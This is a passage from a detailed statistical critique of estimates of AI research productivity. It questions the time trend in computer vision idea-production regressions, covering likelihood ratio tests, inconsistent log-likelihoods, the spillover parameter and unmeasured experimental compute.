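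The appendix also reverses the sign of the knowledge term, giving the period effects as (1 − θ) log A instead of the main text's (θ − 1) log A. This looks like a slip. It doesn't change the fitted intercepts, but it would change any value of θ recovered from them. For example, if log A rises by 0.20 between two years and the intercept falls by 0.10, the main text's formula gives a θ of 0.5, while the appendix's gives 1.5. A θ of 1.5 would mean that the growth rate rises with the stock of knowledge instead of falling.

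### Taking the elasticity from cost shares

Compute rises over time, so a regression has to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Douglas and Verstyuk avoid this by taking their capital elasticity of 0.20 from 2017 cost shares, and they do not fit a trend. Constant returns to scale then make the elasticity of labour 0.80.

Regression can also be misleading here because managers adjust inputs in response to what they learn about productivity, so inputs are correlated with productivity that the analyst cannot observe. For example, a laboratory might give more compute to an idea that already looks promising. The idea's success would then make compute look more productive than it is. Neither a time trend nor period effects would correct for this, because the idea's promise is specific to one project rather than shared across the field.

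Cost shares avoid that bias, but they assume that markets are competitive and that the share from 2017 held for five decades. Douglas and Verstyuk note that capital's share in the whole economy was lower several decades ago. If research organisations followed the same pattern, the model overestimates growth in the early years. They also regard 0.20 as a possible upper bound, because it counts everything not paid to labour as capital, including energy costs.

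With the elasticities fixed, they estimate only one number for each kind of output, the average of log productivity. It sets the height of the predicted line but not its slope. R², the share of the variation in output that the model accounts for, is fairly high throughout:

| Output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Computer chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
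| Their index of machine learning benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification | 12 | 0.66 |

These fits are impressive for a model with so little freedom, but they do not rule out a large trend. Suppose output grows by 10% a year and the model predicts 6%. If both lines are straight, the R² is 0.84, even though the model misses two fifths of the growth. The data before 2000 also have only one observation per decade, too few to show much about shorter swings. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, do not look like outliers, but a slump of a few years could easily fall between two observations.

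The model mostly underpredicted papers and patents in the earlier period and overpredicted them in the last decade. The reverse was true for benchmark performance, especially in chess. A straight line fitted to these errors would tend to slope down for papers and patents and up for benchmarks, although the model uses the same figures for compute and labour in every case. Because even the sign of the trend depends on the measure of output, the trend cannot be a single rate at which AI research becomes more productive. One straight line would also describe patents poorly, because since 2012 they have grown about as fast as the benchmark index. Douglas and Verstyuk leave open the possibility that research productivity has been growing exponentially, which would call for a linear trend in the logged equation.

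## Testing whether the trend improves the fit

The main results of Besiroglu and colleagues show what adding a linear trend does to each of their equations. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Model | Data | Compute elasticity | Human capital elasticity | Trend | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Image classification | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | none | −48.798 |
| A2 | Image classification | 0.140 (0.029) | 0.350 (0.085) | 0.051 (0.014) | −39.787 |
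| B1 | Object detection | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | none | −43.256 |
| B2 | Object detection | 0.253 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.158) | 0.013 (0.030) | −43.187 |
| C1 | Both tasks pooled | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | none | −106.552 |
| C2 | Both tasks pooled | 0.176 (0.017) | 0.298 (0.076) | 0.032 (0.004) | −95.586 |

These numbers come from the preprint's January 2023 revision. *Research Policy* published the article in 2024 (volume 53, issue 7), according to co-author Emery-Xu's own list, *Publications*. Reviewers may have asked for corrections, so these estimates and the inconsistencies described below may not appear in the journal version.

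The trend for image classification is 3.6 times its standard error, which is highly significant, while the one for object detection is less than half its standard error. The two trends differ by 0.038, and the standard error of the difference is 0.033, so the gap could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for object detection runs from about −0.05 to 0.07, which includes the image classification estimate. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that only image classification had a trend.

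Object detection was unlikely to give a clear answer because its gains are much noisier than those in image classification and it has only 40 papers, compared with 96. With a standard error of 0.030, an estimate has to reach about 0.059 to be statistically significant. If object detection had the same trend as image classification, a study of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time.

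### The likelihood ratio test and AIC

Comparing the log-likelihoods is another way to test the trend. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression can't lower the log-likelihood, because the regression can always set the new coefficient to zero and fit as well as before. Even a column of random numbers would usually raise it a little. The likelihood ratio test asks whether the rise is larger than a useless variable would normally produce. Its statistic is twice the rise:

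$$LR = 2\,(\log L_{\text{with}} - \log L_{\text{without}})$$

If the true trend is zero and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the trend adds one coefficient. It would then exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 10.83 only 0.1% of the time. For image classification, the log-likelihood rises by 9.011, so the statistic is 18.0.

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, puts a price on complexity instead of asking about chance. With k estimated parameters,

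$$AIC = 2k - 2\log L$$

and the model with the lower value is preferable. One extra parameter costs 2 points, so the trend pays for itself if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

| Data | LR statistic | Probability of a statistic this large with no trend | Change in AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 18.0 | 0.00002 | −16.0 |
| Object detection | 0.14 | 0.71 | +1.9 |
| Both tasks pooled | 21.9 | 0.000003 | −19.9 |

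The model with a trend scores better on both criteria for image classification and for the pooled data, but on neither for object detection. Adding the trend to a model with only the inputs reduces its squared error by about 17% for image classification, 15% for the pooled data and 0.3% for object detection.

The pooled result is less certain than its standard error suggests. The trend of 0.032 is eight times its standard error of 0.004, but a likelihood ratio statistic of 21.9 corresponds to a ratio of only about 4.8 in ordinary least squares. If the two separate trends are independent estimates of one common trend, combining them gives a standard error of about 0.013, three times the published figure. Pooling also forces the tasks to share their elasticities, which may add some precision, but hardly that much. Besiroglu and colleagues used robust standard errors, which are often too small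 in samples of this size. With a standard error of 0.013, the pooled trend would still be significant at the 5% level, but not overwhelmingly so.

The likelihood ratio test works only if one model is a special case of the other, which is why it suits a trend that an analyst adds to an existing equation. It can't compare a trend with a rival explanation that leaves the date out. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains such a rival, in a model of research at AI companies. Its alternative specification replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

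$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{tra}}}$$

In one model, the number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model, multiplied by x, the benefit of learning from smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative enough, x is 1,000, and a company with ten times the compute of a frontier run can carry out 10,000 experiments. If frontier runs then grow tenfold and research compute stays the same, the number falls to 1,000. Progress at a given level of research compute therefore slows over time, even though the equation has no time term. An analyst could use AIC to compare this model with a time-trend model, provided both are fitted to the same data.

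### Why the compute elasticity rises

Adding the trend to the pooled model raises the elasticity of compute from 0.145 to 0.176 and that of human capital from 0.278 to 0.298. Most people would expect compute's elasticity to fall, because compute grew over the decade and its estimated elasticity without a trend should include the effects of other improvements.

The omitted-variable formula makes this exact. In ordinary least squares, the elasticity from the regression without the trend (the short one) is related to the elasticity from the regression with it (the long one) by

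$$\beta_{\text{short}} = \beta_{\text{long}} + \lambda\delta$$

Here λ is the trend, and δ is the coefficient of log compute in a regression of the date on log compute and all the other variables. It measures how much later a paper tends to be for each unit increase in log compute, with the other variables held fixed. For the four invented papers from 2015 and 2018 in the earlier example, δ is 0.65. With a trend of 0.10, the short regression gives 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.65, or 0.215, as before.

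For the pooled data, the formula gives 0.145 = 0.176 + 0.032δ, so δ must be about −0.97. Among papers with equal human capital and the same controls, one with 2.7 times the compute would tend to have been published about a year earlier. Yet compute in the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

δ could be negative for benign reasons. Compute grew fast in the most demanding models, but it may have grown much less in the average paper, and some later papers aimed to save compute. One of the controls marks models trained on extra data, and if the largest late models mostly used such data, the control would absorb part of the growth in compute. Period effects could also make δ negative, because the relationship between date and compute within a single year could be positive or negative.

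None of these explanations fits a value of −0.97 very well. If every year has its own intercept, papers in the same window differ in date by a few months on average, which is too little for compute to predict differences of a year. If there is a single constant, the standard errors imply that compute varies by a factor of about eight around what the other variables predict. For δ to be −0.97, the correlation between compute and date, after accounting for the other variables, would then have to be about −0.8. A correlation that strong should make the elasticity of compute much harder to estimate once the trend is in the equation, but its standard error fell from 0.022 to 0.017.

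The robustness tables in the same preprint include another set of pooled estimates with one-year windows. There the elasticity of compute rises only from 0.132 to 0.142 and the trend is 0.030, so δ is about −0.33, which is still negative but plausible. The larger jump in the main results may come from an undocumented difference between the two regressions rather than from the trend.

The human capital estimate changes most in image classification, from 0.246 to 0.350. The formula implies that later papers have less human capital than earlier ones with the same compute, which could happen if a growing field drew in many junior researchers. But the formula is only approximate here, because Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the two models with different methods.

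### What happens to the capital share

The elasticities matter to Besiroglu and colleagues mainly because of the capital share, the fraction of its research budget that a firm should spend on computing. In a competitive market with a Cobb-Douglas function, a firm that spends its money well divides it in proportion to the elasticities, so the share is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

For the pooled model without a trend, this is 0.145/0.423, or 34%. The trend has no share because nobody pays for it, but including it changes the elasticities and therefore the result.

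| Data | Share without trend | Share with trend | Predicted productivity growth without trend | Predicted productivity growth with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 31% | 29% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Object detection | 41% | 44% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Both tasks pooled | 34% | 37% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The last two columns show predicted long-run US growth rates if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision. Including the trend changes the shares by two or three percentage points, in either direction. The growth rates are more sensitive because capital's elasticity is in both the numerator and denominator of the growth formula. In object detection, the trend is statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet including it adds 0.8 percentage points to predicted annual growth.

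The broad finding that deep learning is capital-intensive doesn't depend on the trend. In American science and engineering fields, capital's share of research spending is mostly between 3% and 20%. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated deep learning's capital share on 10,000 random resamples of the data and found it significantly above 15% in all six models.

The exact size of the share is much less certain. With 18-month windows, adding a trend to the image classification model raises the share from 32% to 46%, because the elasticity of human capital drops from 0.332 to 0.184. If population grows by 1% a year, an assumption that reproduces the published predictions, the same growth formula then gives 4.4% instead of 1.9%. An analyst could therefore choose the window and add a trend to get a dramatic forecast.

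Spending records would provide an independent check on these shares, but AI companies publish little that would help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) needs a similar cost share to estimate how more capable AI adds to research effort. It asks laboratories for detailed figures, by domain and over time, on their spending on inference compute, which is the compute used to run trained models. Such a series would also show whether the capital share stays constant, as the Cobb-Douglas form requires.

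### Other windows and estimation methods

Besiroglu and colleagues repeated all six regressions with windows of 6, 12 and 18 months. They describe the estimates as mostly similar, which is fair for the compute elasticities but not for the trends. In the table, OLS is ordinary least squares and GLS is generalised least squares, which gives less weight to papers whose gains are harder to predict.

| Data | Window | Trend | Log-likelihood without trend | Log-likelihood with trend | Change |
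|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 months | 0.065 (0.029) | −47.379 (GLS) | −47.958 (GLS) | −0.579 |
| Image classification | 12 months | 0.052 (0.014) | −48.799 (GLS) | −39.786 (OLS) | +9.013 |
| Image classification | 18 months | 0.042 (0.015) | −75.380 (OLS) | −68.709 (OLS) | +6.671 |
| Object detection | 6 months | −0.014 (0.048) | −43.256 (OLS) | −27.169 (OLS) | +16.087 |
| Object detection | 12 months | 0.013 (0.030) | −43.256 (OLS) | −43.187 (OLS) | +0.069 |
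| Object detection | 18 months | 0.054 (0.022) | −44.030 (OLS) | −41.862 (OLS) | +2.168 |
| Both tasks pooled | 6 months | 0.050 (0.020) | −74.276 (GLS) | −76.372 (OLS) | −2.096 |
| Both tasks pooled | 12 months | 0.030 (0.005) | −87.288 (OLS) | −80.164 (OLS) | +7.124 |
| Both tasks pooled | 18 months | 0.020 (0.004) | −95.839 (OLS) | −98.355 (OLS) | −2.516 |

The trend for image classification is positive and more than twice its standard error in all three rows. The six-month trend is not marked as significant in the preprint, although its ratio of 2.2 would usually qualify. Object detection has a significant trend only with 18-month windows, where the trend is about as large as the one for image classification and the likelihood ratio statistic is 4.3, just above the threshold of 3.84.

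The pooled trend is always positive, but it falls from 0.050 to 0.020 as the windows get longer. A standard error of 0.004 or 0.005 doesn't include this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of window rather than from chance.

Some of the log-likelihoods are harder to accept. In the pooled data with 18-month windows, adding the trend lowers the log-likelihood by 2.5. This is impossible if both ordinary least squares regressions use the same papers and the same other variables. The trend coefficient is five times its standard error, so adding the trend should clearly raise the log-likelihood. The two values may have been swapped, in which case the likelihood-ratio statistic would be 5.0, which is significant at the 5% level. The regressions might also use different papers or different intercepts.

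The six-month row for object detection has the opposite problem. A trend of −0.014 with a standard error of 0.048 should hardly change the fit, but adding it raises the log-likelihood by 16. The log-likelihood without the trend, −43.256, is identical to the 12-month value in the next row, so it looks like a copying error. The true value is probably close to −27.2.

Changes of method explain some other odd results. Besiroglu and colleagues tested each regression for errors whose typical size varies between papers, and switched to GLS when they found them. In the pooled six-month row, the model without the trend uses GLS and the one with it uses OLS. GLS can fit better because it lets the size of the errors vary, so the fall of 2.1 can't be used to judge the trend. The six-month row for image classification uses GLS for both models, so a fall there should happen only if the two regressions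 modelled the size of the errors differently.

The same switch occurs between A1 and A2, where it might seem to undermine the strongest result in the study. In fact it can only have made the trend look less useful. OLS is the special case of GLS in which all papers have errors of the same typical size, so its maximum log-likelihood can't be higher. An OLS version of A1 would therefore fit no better than −48.798, and a GLS version of A2 would fit no worse than −39.787. Using either method for both models would give a statistic of at least 18.0. (This assumes that they fitted GLS by maximum likelihood to the same papers, as they say they did.)

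The pooled 12-month models appear in both the main results and the robustness tables, and should be identical. The preprint says that the specifications are the same, but the numbers are not:

| Pooled model, 12-month windows | Compute | Human capital | Trend | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trend, main results | 0.145 | 0.278 | none | −106.552 |
| Without trend, robustness table | 0.132 | 0.245 | none | −87.288 |
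| With trend, main results | 0.176 | 0.298 | 0.032 | −95.586 |
| With trend, robustness table | 0.142 | 0.263 | 0.030 | −80.164 |

Gaps of 19 and 15 in the log-likelihood are far too large to come from rounding. One version may give each task its own yearly intercepts while the other makes the tasks share them, but the preprint doesn't say. The discrepancy matters little for the trend itself, because the robustness figures still give a likelihood ratio statistic of 14.2 instead of 21.9. A value that large would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 samples.

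A few unusual papers could also produce a trend. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore re-estimated the object detection models on all 9,880 samples that leave out three papers. For image classification and the pooled data, they drew a million random samples, each leaving out five papers. Most estimates stayed close to their medians. The object detection check covered every combination, so it would have found the three most influential papers. The million samples for image classification are only 1.6% of those possible, so they probably missed the combination of five papers with the most influence. Besiroglu and colleagues discuss the results as support for their conclusions on capital intensity and give no separate figures for the trend.

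### Whether the two tasks fit one equation

Besiroglu and colleagues prefer the pooled estimates because they rest on more data and are more precise. They also report that the pooled model fits the data better than separate models, based on a likelihood ratio test. Taken literally, the test can't show this, because the pooled model forces tasks to share coefficients that could differ in the separate models, and such a restriction can't improve the fit. At best, the test can show that the pooled model's fit is worse by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

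In the main results, pooling the two tasks worsens the fit substantially. Without trends, the log-likelihoods of the two separate models add up to −92.054, against −106.552 for the pooled model, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 29.0. With trends, the corresponding figures are −82.974 and −95.586, and the statistic is 25.2. Even if each task keeps its own intercepts, pooling makes the tasks share the four remaining coefficients and the typical size of the errors. That makes five restrictions, or six with the trend. The 5% thresholds are 11.1 and 12.6, so on these numbers the test rejects pooling in both cases.

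However, most of the loss in log-likelihood comes from the pooled regression's assumption that errors are the same size for both tasks. In the separate models without trends, typical errors are about 0.40 for image classification and 0.71 for object detection. Imposing a common error size on these models would lower their combined log-likelihood to roughly −102.4, leaving only about 4.1 points of the loss due to the shared coefficients. The corresponding test statistic is 8.3, below the 9.5 needed to reject four shared coefficients. So the weaker claim that the tasks could have the same elasticities may be defensible.

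The same calculation fails when the trend is included. With a common error size, the separate models come to about −97.0, which is worse than the pooled model's −95.6, so the pooled regression must either contain something the separate ones lack or use different data. The same problem is plainer in the robustness figures, where the pooled model without a trend reaches −87.3 and the separate models only −92.1.

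The pooled trend does not independently support the image classification trend, because 96 of its 136 papers come from that task. A precision-weighted average of the two separate trends would give image classification 82% of the weight.

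## Reading the size and sign of the trend coefficient

The pooled trend coefficient of 0.032 means that the gain over baseline from given inputs rises by about 3.3% a year, because the left side of the equation is the log of that gain and e^0.032 is about 1.033. For image classification, the coefficient is 0.051 and the gain rises by about 5.2% a year. The gain is already a growth rate, so these percentages describe how fast that growth rate rises, not how fast technology improves.

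This reading and all those that follow depend on the trend being the equation's whole time path. If each year also has its own intercept, the trend is only part of that path, and Besiroglu and colleagues do not report the intercepts.

### Growth against level

The team that raised accuracy from 76% to 80% achieved a gain of 0.234 in log-odds. Under the pooled trend, a team with the same inputs nine years later would gain 0.312. From the same 76% baseline, it would reach 81.2%, so nine years of trend add 1.2 percentage points.

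Even with a trend of zero, technology can grow without more inputs. If a field gains 0.234 every year from unchanging inputs, and each year's models become the next year's baseline, technology grows about eightfold in nine years and accuracy rises from 76% to 96.3%. With the pooled trend, technology grows elevenfold and accuracy reaches 97.2%.

### What the trend is worth in compute

Dividing the trend by the compute elasticity gives the increase in log compute that would raise the gain by as much as one year does. For the pooled data this is 0.032/0.176, or 0.18, which is about 20% more compute each year. For image classification it is 0.051/0.140, or 0.36, which is about 44%. In terms of human capital, the pooled trend is equivalent to an increase of about 11% a year. This conversion only changes the units and isn't evidence of better use of compute.

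The result depends heavily on the time window, because the trend and the elasticity both change with it:

| Data | 6-month windows | 12-month windows | 18-month windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 92% | 44% | 31% |
| Object detection | −6% | 5% | 26% |
| Both tasks pooled | 47% | 20% | 15% |

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the errors in the trend and elasticity estimates are independent, the 95% interval around the 44% estimate is roughly 13% to 84%.

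Actual compute probably grew faster than this. The estimated doubling time for the most compute-intensive image classification models is 8.7 months, which means 160% more compute each year. With an elasticity of 0.140, that growth adds 0.134 a year to the log gain, about 2.6 times as much as the trend. However, the interval for the doubling time runs from 2.2 to 34.3 months, and at 34.3 months compute adds only 0.034 a year, less than the trend. Compute may also have grown more slowly in the typical paper than in the most compute-intensive ones.

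Other studies of ImageNet measure algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a model of performance to many networks and estimated that new methods halve the compute required every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

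These are equivalent to annual efficiency gains of about 68% and 150%. Their difference from the 44% does not show that the studies disagree. The higher figures are for reaching a fixed level of performance, which gets easier as the baseline rises, whereas the trend is for achieving a fixed gain over that rising baseline.

Suppose the trend is zero and the baseline rises from 76% to 77%. Reaching 80% then takes a gain of 0.178 instead of 0.234. With an elasticity of 0.140, a team needs only about a seventh as much compute to get there. Fast algorithmic progress of the kind Hernandez and Brown measured is therefore compatible with a zero or even negative trend.

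### The sign that the theory implies

Without a separate measure of the stock of knowledge A, the time coefficient combines the effect of that growing stock with any drift in the productivity constant B:

$$\text{trend} = \mu + (\theta-1)\,g$$

Here θ is the spillover parameter, g is the growth rate of knowledge and μ is the growth rate of B. In the basic theory, μ is zero and knowledge grows, so the trend is negative if θ is below 1.

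The implied fall in the gain from given inputs can be large. Suppose accuracy on a test rises from 60% to 90% over nine years. On the logistic scale, technology rises from 1.5 to 9, or about 0.20 a year in growth terms. With θ at 1/2, the value Besiroglu and colleagues use in their growth calculations, the trend should be −0.10, and by the end the same inputs should bring a gain only 41% as large as at the start. But the trends in the main results are positive.

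A θ above 1 can produce a positive trend. If g is 0.20 and B is constant, the pooled trend implies a θ of 1.16 and the image classification trend implies a θ of 1.26. Slower growth of knowledge would imply higher values, such as 1.32 and 1.51 if g is 0.10.

Values above 1 are not unheard of. The survey by Besiroglu and colleagues lists earlier estimates from 0.02 to 1.44. But other work points well below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the same kind of equation to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, and their best fit corresponds to a θ of about −4.4, with a standard error of 2.5. For software, *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, has a default value equivalent to a θ of 0.68. (It divides an elasticity of 0.4 by returns of 1.25. Another step of the same calibration uses 0.14 for that elasticity, which would make θ 0.89.)

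The exact values are hard to compare across fields because θ depends on how technology, A, is measured. Squaring the measure, for example, doubles every growth rate and halves the distance between θ and 1, but it cannot move θ to the other side of 1. The sign of the trend is therefore more informative than its size.

Another possibility is that something outside the equation was making research more productive. Its effect would have to be much larger than the coefficient, because it must also offset the drag from the growing stock. In the example, with θ at 1/2, B has to grow by 0.132 a year to produce a trend of 0.032, so treating 0.032 as the contribution of better software or shared code would understate that contribution by a factor of about four.

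Or the measure of progress may be at fault. Imagine two papers with the same inputs. The earlier one raises accuracy from 60% to 64%, and one published nine years later raises it from 86% to 90%. The trend between them depends on the scale:

| Measure of progress | Earlier paper | Later paper | Trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Log of the rise in accuracy | 0.065 | 0.045 | −0.039 |
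| Gain over baseline, in log-odds | 0.170 | 0.382 | +0.090 |

There are good arguments for the log-odds scale, but here it gives a larger trend than any of the published ones, from two papers that many readers would call equally productive. Typical baselines surely rose over the decade, so the positive sign could depend heavily on the choice of scale.

### The balanced-growth case

Growth models usually describe the long run as a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at a constant rate. If the growth rate of knowledge is constant, rising inputs must exactly offset the drag from the larger stock:

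$$(1-\theta)\,g = \beta g_C + \gamma g_S$$

where g_C and g_S are the growth rates of compute and human capital. Erdil and colleagues derive the same identity for a single input.

Suppose the elasticity of compute is the pooled estimate of 0.176, compute doubles every 8.7 months, and human capital is constant. Compute then grows at 0.954 a year in logs and contributes 0.168. With θ at 1/2, knowledge grows at 0.336 a year, and the drag is half of that, −0.168. A regression on data from this field should give a trend coefficient of −0.168, meaning that the same inputs produce a gain about 15% smaller each year.

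If θ is 3/4 instead, knowledge grows twice as fast, at 0.672, but the drag is only a quarter of that rate, so the trend is again −0.168. On a balanced path with θ below 1, the trend always equals minus the contribution of the measured inputs, so it is negative whenever those inputs are growing, regardless of the exact value of θ.

Steady drift in B does not change this conclusion, although it can make the trend positive for a while. In the following example θ is 1/2, growing inputs contribute 0.10 a year and B also grows by 0.10 a year:

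| Growth rate of knowledge | Drag from the stock | Trend, including drift in B | Yearly change in log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

Knowledge growth accelerates until the drag offsets the combined effect of the inputs and the drift. Going from the first row to the second takes about five and a half years, so a study of a young field could well find a positive trend that would later turn negative, and extrapolating the early trend would miss that change.

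A positive trend together with growing inputs therefore means that gains were accelerating. If compute in the typical paper had grown as fast as in the most demanding ones, the pooled estimates would imply that the typical gain rose by about 0.20 a year in logs, or sixfold over nine years. That fits badly with the derivation of the gain measure, where Besiroglu and colleagues start from a balanced path and assume that growth rates in adjacent periods are about equal. (The measure itself survives, because the gain is the change in log A whether or not growth is steady.)

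The data could still come from a balanced path if inputs per paper were falling. With human capital constant, compute would have to shrink by about 17% a year to give a trend of 0.032. The compute elasticity oddly rises when the pooled model includes the trend, which may mean that later papers used less compute, other things equal. Average compute by year would be a much better test.

Yearly totals for a whole field would not be enough to estimate θ. On a balanced path, the stock of knowledge and the inputs rise together, so the data determine only the ratio of the input elasticity to 1 − θ. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research input in the American data, which makes 67 yearly observations equivalent to about three. Separate papers from the same year help because differences between them can identify the elasticities, so that changes over time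 can identify θ.

### Taking a θ above 1 literally

If θ is above 1, progress accelerates even if the number of researchers, their skill and their computers never change. This is close to what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. But no AI system does the research in the vision equation, so the stock of knowledge alone would have to produce the acceleration.

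If the growth rate initially rises by 3.2% a year because θ is above 1, technology becomes infinite after 1/0.032 ≈ 31 years. At 5.1%, it takes about 20 years. On the logistic scale, infinite technology means only 100% accuracy on the test.

Recent models of AI research produce explosive growth under weaker assumptions about θ. The simplest version of the argument in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is that if algorithm quality has historically grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, growth becomes explosive once better algorithms themselves supply the researchers. With the *GATE* values, including θ = 0.68, the growth rate of algorithm quality A is proportional to $A^{-0.32}I^{0.4}$, where I is research input. If I rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{0.08}$ and keeps rising.

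Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Reading the vision trend as a θ above 1 would mean there are no diminishing returns to overcome, which is a much stronger claim than these models require for explosive growth.

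Besiroglu and colleagues do not make that claim. They discuss the elasticities of compute and human capital at length, but describe the trend only as the coefficient on years from 2012. Their growth model requires β + θ to be below 1, and they keep θ at 1/2 even when they take the elasticities from the equations with a trend. With a θ of 1.16 instead, the formula behind their pooled forecast of 2.4% would give −1.6%, which is meaningless because the model then has no steady growth rate.

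Whether the positive trend can be reconciled with θ = 1/2 depends on the unreported intercepts. If knowledge grows at 0.20 a year and the yearly intercepts fall by 0.132 a year, a trend of +0.032 leaves a total time path of −0.10, as θ = 1/2 implies. If there is only one intercept, the total is +0.032, and θ = 1/2 would require rising productivity or a faulty measure.

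## Checking for unmeasured inputs and other causes

A factor omitted from the equation can produce a time trend if it changes over the years. If the factor has an elasticity of b and grows by r a year relative to the measured inputs, it adds br to the time coefficient. The table shows how much each factor would have to change between 2012 and 2021 to produce the whole trend by itself, assuming no separate yearly intercepts absorb the change.

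| What would have to change | For the pooled trend (0.032) | For the image classification trend (0.051) |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute per unit of measured compute | rises 5.1-fold | rises 27-fold |
| True human capital per unit of measured human capital | rises 2.6-fold | rises 3.7-fold |
| Age of the baseline | from 12 to 16 months | from 12 to 19 months |
| Baseline accuracy, if new models always gain the same number of percentage points | from 75% to 83% | from 75% to 86% |

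Unmeasured inputs would have to grow a lot to explain the time trend, but fairly small shifts in how progress is measured would be enough. If θ is 1/2, either cause would have to be stronger, because it would also have to offset the drag from the growing stock of knowledge.

### Experiments outside the final training run

Besiroglu and colleagues count only the compute used in the final training run. If that run used half of a project's compute in 2012, its share would have to fall to about a tenth by 2021 to produce the pooled trend. The ratio of trial-run to final-run compute would have to rise from 1 to 9.3, or 28% a year. If final-run compute doubled every 8.7 months, as in the most compute-intensive image classification models, trial-run compute would have to grow 3.3-fold every year. To produce the image classification trend, the final run's share would have to fall from half to less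 than 2%.

For extra trials to affect the time trend, the final run's share of a project's compute must also fall over time among runs of the same size. If big projects use proportionally more compute on trials than small ones, unmeasured compute rises with measured compute, and the regression includes its effect in the elasticity instead.

Nobody has such figures for the vision papers, but some exist for recent AI companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column shows the share that final runs would have needed nine years earlier for the change in share to produce a trend of 0.032.

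| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Share needed nine years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 49% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 63% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 116%, which is impossible |

Hidden compute can therefore be large enough to matter, but these shares are from a single date, and only a change in the share over time could produce a trend. The companies also build language and video models, and their R&D budgets include synthetic data and unreleased models, which few vision papers would involve. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, since it drops to 12.2% without the company's video models.

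The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's final runs would have used 17.5% of its operations, and the share nine years earlier would have had to be 90%. The spending total is also uncertain. Epoch AI mentions a 2024 figure for OpenAI of $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute. With a total of $4 billion, final runs' share of spending would be 12%.

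GPT-5 shows what can go wrong when a regression includes only final training compute. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. In the data, GPT-5 would be a better model trained with less compute, and the regression would attribute the difference to time or skill, however much OpenAI had spent on experiments. Using total compute budgets wouldn't solve this problem, because they include the compute for serving customers. This is true of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, which is about three times its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI.

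The best check would be to ask the vision researchers for the total processor-hours of their projects and use those in the regression. Many old records are probably gone, but a few dozen answers about early and late papers would be enough to tell whether the ratio had risen fivefold.

### Data, pretraining and hardware use

Larger training sets would push the trend up, because the equations include only whether a model used extra data, not how much. A simple check is to fit the equation only to models trained without extra data. In image classification, these models all use the same training images, so their quantity of data cannot have grown.

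I would not expect the trend to disappear, because far more of Besiroglu and colleagues' models lack extra data than use it. Suppose a quarter of the papers use extra data and its elasticity is 0.10. The amount of extra data would then have to grow 3.6-fold a year, or about 100,000-fold in nine years, to produce a trend of 0.032.

Pretraining is harder to rule out as a cause of the trend. Object detection models usually start from a backbone, a network already trained to classify images. If the compute estimate covers only the detector's own training run, it omits the backbone's compute. Growth in backbone size over the years would then raise the estimated trend. Re-estimating the trend with the backbone's compute included would show how large this effect is.

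Besiroglu and colleagues also recorded whether researchers augmented their training or test images, for example by cropping or mirroring them, but their published equations do not include this variable. Combining predictions for several versions of a test image can raise accuracy, but it uses extra compute that estimates of training compute leave out. If this practice became more common over time, it would add to the time trend. Because the variable is already in their dataset, this check would probably take less work than any of the others.

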